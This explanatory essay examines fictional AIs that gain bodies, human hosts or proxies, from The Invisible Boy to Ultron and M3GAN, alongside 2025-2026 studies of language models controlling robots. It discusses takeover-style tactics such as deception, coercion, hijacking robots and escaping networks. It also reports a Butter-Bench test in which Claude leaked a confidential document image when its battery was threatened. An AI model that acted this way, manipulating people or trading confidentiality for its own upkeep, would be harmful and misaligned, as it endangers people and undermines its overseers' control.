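# Fictional AIs that seek bodies and human hosts, and what they imply about real AI

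## What keeps a machine mind from acting in the physical world?

A disembodied AI runs on computers and has no body, so it can affect the world only through signals. Science fiction has told stories about such machines since at least the 1950s, and in many of them the machine can calculate, talk and plan but cannot handle physical objects. So it builds a robot, takes over somebody's body, or finds a person who will do what it asks. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a hostile program makes bodies for itself. In *Upgrade* (2018), an implanted chip called STEM moves the limbs of a paralysed man. In *Transcendence* (2014), a machine heals sick people and then links them into a network that it can act through.

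The difficulty exists outside fiction too. Every computer program, including the most capable AI models of 2026, outputs electrical signals, which other equipment turns into text, pictures or commands. Whether anything moves depends on what equipment is connected.

### From signal to movement

An actuator is a device, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm, that turns a signal into physical movement or force. It needs both a control signal and a source of energy, and the signal itself usually carries very little energy.

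When a program that keeps a factory's water tank full calculates that the level is too low, it sends a weak electric current down a cable. At the valve, a small device converts the current into air pressure, and compressed air pushes the valve's stem, widening the opening so that water flows. The program supplies only a number, and the force that moves the valve comes from a compressor elsewhere on the site.

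Good control also requires measuring the result. In an open-loop system, the controller sends its command and receives no information about whether the motion happened. A closed-loop system adds a sensor, here a gauge in the tank, so that the program can compare the result with the target and correct the valve. If the water fails to rise because a pipe upstream has rusted through, the program can only detect from the gauge that something is wrong, and a person has to repair the pipe.

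The general problem is the physical-world bottleneck, the limit on what an AI can achieve because it needs hands, materials, machines and time, rather than because it lacks intelligence. An actuator can do only the jobs it was built for, so no command will make a water valve replace its own gasket. Even with a flawless design for a robot, an AI still needs steel to build it. Energy arrives through cables and fuel lines that people own and can shut off. A cleverer planner can often save time by finding a quicker process or wasting fewer attempts, but metal still has to cool and cargo still has to cross oceans, and faster thinking can shorten those waits only to a limited extent.

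How much a machine can do in the physical world depends on its surroundings as well as its mind. The same program can do almost nothing physical in a sealed room, but a great deal in a building where the doors, heating and workshop tools take commands over a network.

### A body, a host or a proxy

Fictional machine minds act in the physical world in three ways. The first is through a built body, a robot or synthetic organism made for the machine to control. The second is through a host, a person whose movements or mind the machine controls directly. The third is through a proxy, a person who acts for the machine because of pay, threats, deception or belief but keeps control of their own body.

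A machine without a body needs hands to build one, so it must find a factory, a workshop or a finished robot that someone has left unattended. Taking over a human host avoids the manufacturing, because people already have hands, but the machine has to get at the person's brain or nerves. In most stories that means surgery, which also requires hands.

Proxies are much easier to acquire than bodies or hosts. The machine only needs a way to communicate, which a disembodied AI must have if it can affect anything at all. But proxies are less reliable, because they can refuse, misunderstand, do the job badly or go to the police. This suggests that a machine starting with nothing would naturally talk someone into helping first and acquire bodies and hosts later. One of the earliest films on the subject follows that order almost exactly.

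### *The Invisible Boy*

*The Invisible Boy* (1957) is an American children's film directed by Herman Hoffman. MGM released it to bring back Robby the Robot, the popular mechanical servant from *Forbidden Planet* (1956). Its villain is a malign and fully aware supercomputer, "probably the first such AI in movies" according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film. Turner Classic Movies (TCM) has the fullest synopsis of the convoluted plot.

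The computer sits in an underground laboratory and holds the sum of human knowledge. Only Dr Tom Merrinoe has authority to operate it. Early in the film, a general asks it to check the fuel estimates for an experimental rocket. The computer returns a figure that differs from the scientists' own, and they adjust the rocket to match. Merrinoe then asks for advice about his ten-year-old son Timmie, who is bored by mathematics. The computer replies that it can conclude nothing without direct contact with the boy, so the following Saturday Merrinoe leaves the two of them alone together. The computer has no arms, but it has twice changed something physical (the rocket, and who is in the room) just by advising people who trust it, and Merrinoe has unknowingly acted as its proxy.

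Once Timmie is in front of it, the computer hypnotises him with its lights and gives him new skills. He goes home, beats his father at chess and asks to play with Robby. The robot is then a heap of parts that Merrinoe and his colleagues had dismissed as junk, as Eder recounts in *The Invisible Boy (1957)*, but Timmie puts it together. It is debatable whether he now counts as a host. The machine has altered his mind directly, which fits the definition, but he moves his own limbs and spends most of the film doing what a ten-year-old would want to do anyway.

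The computer gets its body through one of those wishes. Timmie wants to fly on a giant kite, but Robby will not allow it because the robot's basic directive forbids harm to the boy. Timmie takes Robby to the computer for an adjustment, and the computer puts the robot under its own orders. After that, according to Eder, Robby sometimes seems to follow the boy's orders openly and the computer's much more quietly.

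Now that the computer can act through Robby, it can make human hosts. Robby abducts scientists and officers one by one and, according to the SF Encyclopedia, implants electronic receivers in the brains of prominent men. A doctor uncovers the scheme when he finds a transistor assembly in the body of a murdered colonel during an autopsy. When the president of the United States returns Merrinoe's emergency call, the controlled scientists wrestle Merrinoe away from the telephone and assure the president that the project is stable. Robby could have broken the telephone, but the president would probably not have accepted a robot's reassurance.

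The computer is still stuck because it needs a numerical code that only Merrinoe knows. Accounts of the code's purpose differ. In TCM's synopsis, the code unlocks the computer's information and gives the computer access to the military rocket. Merrinoe thinks the computer will use the rocket to put itself into orbit and control the earth from there. In *The Invisible Boy (Pan Productions, MGM, 1957)*, Conlan (2023) says the code unlocks all of the computer's functions, and that a copy is in a safe-deposit box that is to stay shut until Merrinoe's death. According to Mana Pop's review *The Invisible Boy*, which quotes much of the dialogue, the code lets the computer leave the building without setting off explosives that its builders installed there.

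In any of these versions, the obstacle is a lock, which is slightly different from lacking hands. The film's premise is that the machine has all human knowledge except one number, which only one man knows. More intelligence does not help it much, because it has to get the man to talk.

It tries a threat. Robby has Timmie aboard the rocket, and the boy will die slowly unless his father gives up the code, within 48 hours in TCM's telling and 58 in the line that Mana Pop quotes. This is an attempt to turn Merrinoe into a proxy for a second time, now by coercion, and he refuses. The computer then orders Robby to begin the torture, and Robby does not obey either. TCM puts this down to the robot's love for the boy and Conlan to remnants of its original programming, while in Mana Pop's version Robby resists just long enough for Timmie to switch the safety rules back on. When father and son later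 come to destroy the computer, it hypnotises them both and orders Robby to kill them. Robby destroys the computer. (A machine that could hypnotise Merrinoe might have tried it earlier, on the matter of the code.)

The computer's plot depends heavily on things other people have supplied. A dead colleague of Merrinoe's supposedly brought Robby the robot back from the future, and a child reassembled it. The army provides the rocket. Conlan notes that the computer had overridden its built-in limits seven times in 29 years, which Merrinoe discovers by going through its punch cards. Its power had grown over that time, but the conspiracy only gets going when somebody brings it a boy.

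The SF Encyclopedia takes the ending to imply that a machine deserves more trust if it has a human shape. The ending can also be read as showing that Robby is a poor actuator, because an actuator follows its control signal and Robby has rules, and perhaps affections, of its own. A robot with a mind can refuse much as a human proxy can, so a machine that takes one over has not fully solved the problem of getting others to cooperate.

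### Wanting a body for its own sake

The 1957 computer's stated plan is to seek out organic life, down to the smallest virus, until "All will be sterile. All will be myself," as quoted by Mana Pop. The robot Robby, the implanted men and the rocket are all means to that end. The computer shows no curiosity about what it is like to be Robby, and it would have had no reason to prefer a body if some other device had served as well.

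Other fictional machines want bodies because they want to live, to feel or to have offspring. Conlan counts *Demon Seed* (1977) among the descendants of *The Invisible Boy*. Both films have a rogue computer that its maker cannot contain, but the motives differ. In *Demon Seed*, the computer Proteus IV takes over its designer's automated house, imprisons his wife Susan and forces her to bear its child. By then it controls the locks, the shutters and a mechanical arm on a motorised wheelchair. It has also built a shape-changing machine out of metal triangles in the basement laboratory, and the machine kills a visitor. Proteus can therefore already act in the physical world. It wants the child so that it can go on living in a form that humanity will have to accept, and the film ends with the child saying, in the computer's voice, "I'm alive."

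Spike Jonze's screenplay for *Her* (2013) treats the same wish gently. Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice, tells her user Theodore that she has imagined walking beside him, feeling the weight of a body and having an itch on her back for him to scratch. After they become a couple, she finds a service that provides human surrogates. Isabella, an unpaid surrogate, comes to the flat wearing an earpiece and a tiny camera that looks like a mole on her cheek, and silently acts out the embraces that go with Samantha's words. Isabella is a proxy, since she alone controls her body, and the encounter fails for that reason. Theodore stops when her lip quivers and he sees a stranger with feelings of her own.

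*Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a Japanese animated film, gives both motives to one character. The Puppet Master is a program that a government section created for political purposes and that became sentient while roaming the networks. It downloads itself into a manufactured cybernetic body because it has no other way to escape the section's network. Then it asks Major Kusanagi, a security agent with a human brain and an almost wholly artificial body, to merge her mind with its own. It has concluded that life consists of reproducing and dying, and it wants to do both. It hardly needs the merger to act in the physical world, since it has been taking control of other people's minds since early in the film.

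One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a substitute for a body would do. The computer in *The Invisible Boy* could carry out its plan with a remote-controlled crane, or with an obedient clerk who had the right code. A crane would not give Samantha what she wants. Only the computer's motive concerns the physical-world bottleneck, so a story built on Samantha's is weak evidence about how much software can do without a body. Samantha can already do a lot without one. She books restaurants, deals with Theodore's lawyer, finds a publisher for his letters and, in one scene, steers him through a crowd to a pizza counter while his eyes are closed. Although the night with Isabella fails as romance, Samantha had persuaded a stranger by email, without payment, to cross the city and do something physical on her behalf.

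A machine can also run into the bottleneck without longing for anything or having an inner life. The program that fills the water tank, for example, has no desires but still cannot repair the pipe.

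## How does Ultron get his bodies?

Ultron, the villain of Marvel's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, needs parts, a factory, a rare metal and an expert to get the body he wants. In the film, written and directed by Joss Whedon, the Avengers are a team of superheroes funded by Tony Stark, an inventor who fights in powered armour as Iron Man. Stark wants a program called Ultron that could run the Iron Legion, his squad of unmanned robots, and protect the Earth without him, but he doesn't have an artificial mind good enough to do this.

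The team then recovers an alien sceptre from Baron von Strucker, a leader of the villainous organisation Hydra, at his base in the fictional East European country of Sokovia. Stark and his colleague Bruce Banner find something like an artificial mind in the sceptre's gem and secretly use it to finish the program. Three days of work seem to produce nothing, but Ultron then wakes up during an Avengers party. He decides almost at once that saving the Earth means exterminating humanity, and he appears to destroy J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's AI assistant.

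### Parts, a factory and two allies

Ultron wakes up in a building full of robots that Stark designed for an AI to command, whereas the computer in *The Invisible Boy* had to wait years for somebody to bring it a boy, and then for the boy to bring it a robot. Shmoop's *Avengers* study guide says Ultron builds a body out of discarded Iron Man parts, while the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Avengers* page says he takes over the Iron Legion. Ferdy on Films' *Avengers* review makes clear that he does both. He assembles a crude body himself from Stark's parts, and the heroes destroy it in the fight that follows.

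Ultron survives the loss of this body by escaping through the internet. The sceptre cannot travel that way, so one surviving robot has to carry it to Sokovia. Ultron also tries to get the launch codes for the world's nuclear weapons. Launching them would be his quickest way to kill everyone, and he could do it without a body or most of what he later acquires. J.A.R.V.I.S., another program, has survived by scattering himself across the internet, and he keeps Ultron from getting the codes.

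Ultron moves into Strucker's base in Sokovia. The Avengers have raided it and captured Strucker, but Hydra's technology is still there, and Ultron uses it to improve his own body and build an army of drones. The drones have no wishes of their own and do exactly what he orders, so he avoids the trouble that the 1957 computer had with Robby.

Ultron persuades his first human helpers, Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, to join him. They are Sokovian twins who gained powers from Strucker's experiments with the sceptre. Pietro moves at superhuman speed, and Wanda can read minds and fill them with visions. A bomb made by Stark's company killed their parents. Ultron offers them revenge on Stark but hides his plan to wipe out humanity, so they act as his proxies partly from belief and partly because he has deceived them.

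### The metal and the expert

Next he needs vibranium, an extraordinarily strong fictional metal. Ulysses Klaue, an arms dealer in South Africa, has a supply, and Ultron pays for it by moving billions into his account over the internet. The deal is almost done when Klaue remarks that Ultron must be one of Stark's machines. Ultron loses his temper and severs Klaue's arm. Shmoop reads this as anger at the idea that anyone owns him. The Avengers then arrive to stop Ultron, and he needs the twins' help to escape with the metal. Wanda disables most of the team with hallucinations.

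Helen Cho, a geneticist in Seoul and a friend of the Avengers, invented the Regeneration Cradle, a machine that makes synthetic tissue. Ultron has a chance to kill her during the fight at the party but does not, probably because he already has a use for her, though the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki calls this decision mysterious. In Seoul, he uses the sceptre to take control of her mind, which makes her a host.

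Cho keeps all her skill while Ultron controls her. She uses the cradle to combine vibranium with organic cells and sets the sceptre's gem in the new body's forehead to power it. The only step left is to transfer Ultron's mind into the body.

### The upload

Wanda cannot read Ultron's mind while his body is metal, as he remarks when they first meet. Once he starts transferring his mind into a body with living tissue, she can. She discovers his plan to exterminate humanity, and she and her brother turn against him.

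Ultron flees the laboratory with the cradle before the transfer is finished. Shmoop credits the interruption to Captain America, Hawkeye and Black Widow, three of the Avengers, who attack him in Seoul. But the twins have already deserted him, and they later help Captain America rescue passengers from a train that Ultron has derailed. Hawkeye gets the cradle back to Stark's tower. Over the violent objections of their teammates, Stark and Banner load J.A.R.V.I.S., the program Ultron thought he had destroyed, into the body Ultron had prepared for himself. Thor, the Norse god of thunder, brings it to life with lightning. The new being takes the name Vision and sides with the Avengers.

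The setback does not stop his plan. He has vibranium left over, and the Hydra base also holds anti-gravity technology from the Chitauri, aliens who invaded Earth in an earlier film. With these he builds a machine that lifts much of the Sokovian capital into the sky, so that he can drop it like a meteor. (The SF Encyclopedia has him raise the city in order to manufacture robots in peace, but the meteor is the better reading. The encyclopedia itself quotes his line "When the earth starts to settle, God throws a stone at it.")

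Ultron could therefore have killed everyone without the body in Seoul, because he had the base, the drones, the metal and the alien machinery he needed. The synthetic body would have made him much stronger, and Shmoop quotes him telling Captain America that the cradle holds "The power to make real change". But much of his interest in it seems to come from a wish, like Samantha's in *Her*, to be something other than what his maker made.

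In "What If... Ultron Won?", a 2021 episode of Marvel's animated series *What If...?*, Ultron's transfer into Vision's body succeeds. He then kills most of the Avengers, collects the other magical stones and destroys all life in the universe. His power to threaten other galaxies comes mostly from the stones rather than the android body.

### Did having a body make him easier to beat?

In *Building Ultron*, a post for the Society for Neuroscience's BrainFacts site, Godwin (2015) argued that Ultron became beatable once he had "placed himself in a bottle". Godwin thought a real rogue AI might watch, wait and nudge events over many human lifetimes, without dramatic fights.

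The film only partly supports this. Ultron loses his first body but escapes within moments, and later he has an army of drones to move between. He is trapped only when Vision cuts off his access to the internet during the last battle. After that, his mind exists only in the machines around him, and the heroes can hunt them down. Wanda destroys his main body, and Vision destroys the last drone. So a body is a weakness for Ultron only when he can't leave it. A machine mind with copies elsewhere could survive the loss of any number of bodies, though it would have fewer resources.

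Godwin's claim about the fighting is better supported. Ultron picks unnecessary fights, especially with Klaue, when a more patient machine would have bought the metal and left. He also kills Strucker partly to draw the Avengers out.

### Which steps depend on magic?

Several of Ultron's needs are realistic even though the objects are not. Besides a factory, a machine that builds others may need a material that very few people hold. It may also need a specialist to run advanced equipment, as Ultron needs Cho even though he can read the whole internet. Paying Klaue is the most ordinary step, because an arms dealer will sell to a stranger who can pay. Only the metal and the buyer are science fiction. Seizing a company's robots over its network is also plausible in outline, though it is unclear whether present AI systems could run such robots well.

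The sceptre is a plot cheat because it solves four separate problems. Stark cannot create the mind, so he finds one in the sceptre's gem, where it lives "djinn-like", as the SF Encyclopedia puts it. Ultron needs capable allies, and the sceptre has already given the Maximoffs their powers. It also makes Cho obey, and its gem then powers the new body. Without it, a writer would have had to solve each problem another way, and getting Cho's help would probably have been the hardest. A real machine would have to rely on her as a proxy who might quietly ruin the work, whereas the sceptre gives Ultron her full expertise without that risk.

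The film also makes building bodies unrealistically fast. In a prose version on the e-book platform Zhangyue, Cho says that her cradle could repair Hawkeye's wound in twenty minutes, and that the process works instantaneously at the molecular level. Such a machine would make growing a body a quick task. The drones appear almost as easily. Nobody delivers steel, motors or computer chips to the Sokovian base, nobody repairs its tools, and no batch of drones comes out faulty, whereas a real factory relies on hundreds of suppliers and takes far longer to multiply its output. The critic Shamus Young (2015), in *The Avengers*, complained that people in the film invent world-changing things in about the time it takes to heat a snack. This speed matters more for the present question than the talking robots do, because time is a large part of the physical-world bottleneck, and the film removes nearly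 all of the time needed.

Even so, a real defender would recognise a weak point in the plot, which is Ultron's reliance on Strucker's base for his drones, his improved body and the anti-gravity technology. Godwin lists restricted access to manufacturing among the partial safeguards against a rogue AI, but doubts that any barrier would hold a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If the Avengers had emptied or guarded the base after their raid, Ultron would have had to start again elsewhere with one robot and a stolen sceptre. Guarding Cho's laboratory would have saved Cho and denied Ultron the synthetic body, but the last part of the film shows that he could have carried on without it.

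### Ultron and the Vision in the comics

The Ultron of the comics starts as a robot, so he never has to look for a first body. Roy Thomas and John Buscema introduced him in *The Avengers* in the summer of 1968. In the origin story that soon followed, Hank Pym, a scientist and founding Avenger, builds the robot and models its mind on his own brain patterns. The robot becomes sentient and hypnotises Pym into forgetting that it ever existed, so Pym does not know there is anything to switch off. It then rebuilds itself repeatedly, without anyone's help or permission, until it is Ultron-5.

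What he lacks is a way into the Avengers' headquarters. He gets it by hypnotising their butler, Edwin Jarvis, who can betray the team and hand over plans of the building. Ultron then uses him a second time. He has been leading a gang of villains in disguise as the hooded Crimson Cowl, and according to the Marvel Database, he has the brainwashed Jarvis dress as the Cowl and unmask, so that both the Avengers and Ultron's own gang take the butler for the mastermind. Jarvis has no special strength or scientific knowledge, and his use to Ultron is that people let him through the door. (The film's J.A.R.V.I.S. borrows his name, which means that one Jarvis serves Ultron in 1968 and another takes his body in 2015.)

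The Vision first appears in the October 1968 issue, where Ultron builds him as a weapon against the Avengers. But the Vision has a mind of his own and joins the Avengers instead, so the story ends as Robby's does. In the film, the Vision is no longer meant to be a servant, but a body for Ultron himself to occupy. That should remove the danger of disobedience, because Ultron would have nobody to command, but another mind could still occupy the empty body before he does.

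In later comics, Ultron gets around disobedience by hiding a program in the Vision and two of his other creations. It compels them to rebuild him whenever he is destroyed, without their knowing it, even if they hate him and fight him. His main body is usually made of adamantium, an almost unbreakable metal, but when he commands hundreds of bodies he cannot get enough of it, so the rest are made of steel or a lower grade of adamantium.

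*VisionQuest*, a Disney+ series that ended in November 2026, returns to the film's version of the pair. In the series, Vision copied Ultron into a sealed part of his own mind during the 2015 battle, and Ultron has been painting there ever since. Ultron doesn't need the sceptre to get Vision's body, because Vision hands him control in desperation when he cannot defeat another android, Jocasta. Ultron then betrays him. Vision gets the body back only by letting Ultron out, and Ultron makes himself a new one from Jocasta's nanobots (microscopic robots).

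### Bodies on loan in two films of 2025

The programs in *Tron: Ares*, directed by Joachim Rønning, get their bodies without a factory. They live in a digital world called the Grid, and two rival companies, ENCOM and Dillinger Systems, use particle lasers to print them in the real world as solid bodies and vehicles. A printed program lasts 29 minutes and then crumbles. Julian Dillinger, who runs Dillinger Systems, presents a program called Ares to his shareholders as the "perfect, expendable soldier". Ares can return to the Grid and be printed again, so the time limit applies to each visit to the real world, a little like the battery life of a real robot.

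The short life keeps Ares dependent on his owner, Dillinger, because he must return to Dillinger's machines every half hour and so cannot easily desert. A "permanence code" lets printed things last, and Dillinger sends Ares to capture Eve Kim, the head of ENCOM, who has found it. Ares instead offers to free her if she helps him become permanent. He gets the code from a digital version of Kevin Flynn, the programmer who created it, and at the end of the film he is travelling the world on his own.

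His deputy, Athena, and the other programs still rely on equipment that people control. When Dillinger's mother tries to switch off the lasers, Athena kills her, taking literally an order to get the code "by any means". Eve's colleagues then shut down the Dillinger mainframe, and no more of its programs can return to the real world. The laser prints bodies for the programs in moments, but it belongs to someone else. It removes more difficulty than any other miracle in the film, because it replaces the parts, factory, metal and expert that Ultron needed.

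In *M3GAN 2.0*, written and directed by Gerard Johnstone, the AI M3GAN asks for a body. The engineer Gemma built M3GAN as an AI-driven robot, which turned murderous in the first film. Two years later, the program survives as a backup in Gemma's smart home. A military android called AMELIA, built from M3GAN's copied design, has escaped its handlers, and M3GAN offers to help stop it in return for a new body.

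Gemma has good reason to refuse M3GAN a proper body, and at first she gives it only a Moxie, a small and harmless companion robot, until it proves trustworthy. M3GAN correctly warns her where AMELIA will strike and reveals an underground bunker that it has built and stocked in case AMELIA takes over the world. Gemma and her team then build the proper body. M3GAN built the bunker without a body, which suggests that it already had some way of getting heavy work done.

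Ultron hides his purpose from everyone who helps him and loses them when they discover it. M3GAN has to win over people who already know what it has done, which takes longer and lets them set terms. M3GAN's new body has a failsafe in one arm that burns out nearby electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. In the final fight, M3GAN holds on to AMELIA while Gemma sets off the failsafe, and the pulse destroys both androids. M3GAN survives because it has left a second backup on Gemma's computer.

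## Can AI systems run robot bodies today?

Ultron takes over working robots, and they obey him immediately. A real AI model can do something similar, but more slowly and clumsily. The best models of late 2026 can connect to a robot somebody else built, look through its cameras and get it to do simple jobs. They do far better when the robot has its own software for balance and grip, but they still cannot reliably load a dishwasher.

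### How a language model controls a robot

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and images and produces text. To control a robot with one, an engineer sends it pictures from the robot's camera and a task, such as "put the plate on the stove". The model writes an instruction, other software turns the instruction into movement, and the camera sends back a new picture. This is a closed loop like the water tank's, with a camera in place of the gauge.

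*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared several kinds of instruction a model can give a robot, from very detailed to very general. At the most detailed level, the model sets the force of each motor directly. It can also write a program that reads the sensors and drives the motors without further help from the model, or train a new controller by trial and error in a simulator. At the most general level, it steers a ready-made controller. For example, it might tell a robot dog to walk forward at a certain speed, and a separate neural network turns that command into leg movements.

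The ready-made controller works best, partly because language models are too slow to keep a legged robot balanced. Such a robot falls over unless something corrects its joints about 83 times a second, according to Berman and colleagues, and language models could give a command only every two and a half to five seconds. Even when the testers paused the simulation to let the models think, none got a fallen humanoid robot to its feet. With a ready-made gait, models could walk a robot dog to a marked table, though they easily lost track of where it was.

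The language model usually decides what to do next, and faster software keeps the robot upright and its grip steady. If an AI hijacked a fleet of robots, that faster software would probably already be installed. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model can act capably if it has access to a competent controller, so safety tests of the model alone will underestimate what it can do.

### Models trained on robot movement

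Another kind of model learns the movements themselves. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to a problem Google researchers met in 2022. The language model in their SayCan system could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps, such as finding a rag, but it could not move the robot's arm. Producing good movements was a bigger obstacle than planning.

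The next year, Google took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes a picture and a request and outputs numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares its importance to that of GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how many different tasks a single language model could do. But RT-2 was slow. Its largest version, which ran on four AI chips outside the robot, gave only one to three commands a second.

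A vision-language-action model (VLA) is trained on many examples of a robot arm at work, whereas a general language model has to work out movements from general knowledge about the world. Many humanoid robots use both. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a reasoning model plans the task and a VLA turns the plan into low-level commands.

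### What models could do in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of four staff, none of them robotics experts, a day to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

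People still did much of the work and made some of the mistakes. The Claude team told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Neither team got a dog to fetch the ball by itself. Without human help, Claude Opus 4.1, the model the Claude team used, got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

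*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested models without human partners. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and no arms, and its job was to deliver butter to someone in the building. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. They attempted six tasks five times each, and three people steered the same robot through a web page for comparison.

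The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for the human operators. No model ever detected that the person it was looking for had moved from the place marked on the map, though the human operators always did. The models rarely waited for anyone to take the butter. Grok 4 announced its delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Some models drove the robot towards stairs until the testers explained that it had wheels. Even after that explanation, one model drove it over the edge while trying to photograph the stairs as a warning.

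These failures happened because the models misjudged space and missed what people around them were doing. The robot had no hands, so poor manipulation was not the cause. Having a body also exposed the models to a new kind of pressure. The testers let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude sent the picture, although Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

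### Results from 2026

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the robot dog experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model could place the dog behind the ball, but it still could not control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back.

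For someone worried about a machine taking over other people's robots, the time needed to connect to a robot matters more than the task with the ball. Connecting to unfamiliar hardware held up a team of engineers until after lunch. Less than a year later, a model did it in a few minutes, though a person had to supply the cable. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, published on an MIT site, suggests that AI agents (models that act through software tools) may soon be able to use any physical robot as they now use any digital tool.

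The models had more trouble driving a real robot. In the trials by Berman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 classed a small bin as safely out of the way, then walked the robot dog into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. No model could steer the dog through one full lap of the office corridors.

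The next advance came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Earlier language models had mostly given a robot general instructions, but Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should go. According to Williams, an OpenAI employee set it up with a robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that the arm cost about $150. Ordinary software still converted each gripper position into joint angles. When somebody had Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds.

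By November, models were controlling whole humanoids in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

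The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in. Every model also walked to a goal without disturbing any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

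A simulation lets testers run hundreds of attempts and change the room each time, which makes it a good test of whether a model understands a task and can recover from a bad start. It is less informative about the effects of dirt, worn parts, weak batteries or people walking past, which is partly why Sharrock and colleagues used a real robot.

Language models succeed less often on real robots when the tasks are hard. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Easier tasks can cost much less. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra use a real two-armed robot to pick out the right objects. It succeeded 90% of the time,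 compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.

Progress has recently been very fast. Playground measures a robot-control system by its odds of outscoring an older one. The leading system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. If the faster pace lasted another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter of them. The faster projection is risky to rely on because two models released within eight days of each other produced most of the recent jump. But a forecast based only on the record before September would have missed that jump.

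### One job in a car factory

The best factory result comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what the laboratory called its most capable VLA in November 2026. DeepMind tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to the news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). One model followed the overall job while another moved the arms and hands.

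The trial shows that a humanoid can do useful work among real parts on a real line. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, who has a stake in the result, credited it to a few weeks of extra training. He also said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026).

It is harder to judge how close this is to replacing a worker, partly because, as 凤凰网科技 points out, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. A robot with a 96% success rate fails about once in 25 attempts, and somebody has to deal with each failure. If a job took twenty such steps in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, the robot would complete it only about 44% of the time. Factories also suit robots unusually well, since the same parts arrive in the same bins all day. The trial covered only one job, while a drone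 army like Ultron's would need to do thousands of different jobs.

### Is dexterity still the hard part?

Some roboticists doubt that better language models will solve the main problem. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, said, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* excerpts the Samuel Greengard article that quotes him.

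A common version of this argument concerns touch. Someone putting a key into a lock feels it catch and adjusts, often without looking. A camera gives a robot much less information about these forces than touch would, and the text and pictures that language models learn from contain very little of it. If that is right, a model could know everything written about locks and still have trouble using a key.

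Several of the 2026 results fit this account. GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心. The two tasks need much the same plan and differ mainly in how precisely the piece must be placed. DeepMind's own July figures, reported in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, follow the same pattern. A humanoid with many-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, probably because it had to line up the threads first. It tied a bin bag in 44% of attempts. The November model improved success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, but even a doubling would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%.

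Other results count against the argument from touch. The designer of a set of challenge tasks for humanoids expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but when he visited the company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both by vision alone. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The robots had learned each task from people who guided them through it hundreds of times by remote control. Generalist, another robotics company, has collected over half a million hours of data from people doing manual jobs with pincers on their hands. Its GEN-1 model has reached 99% reliability, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

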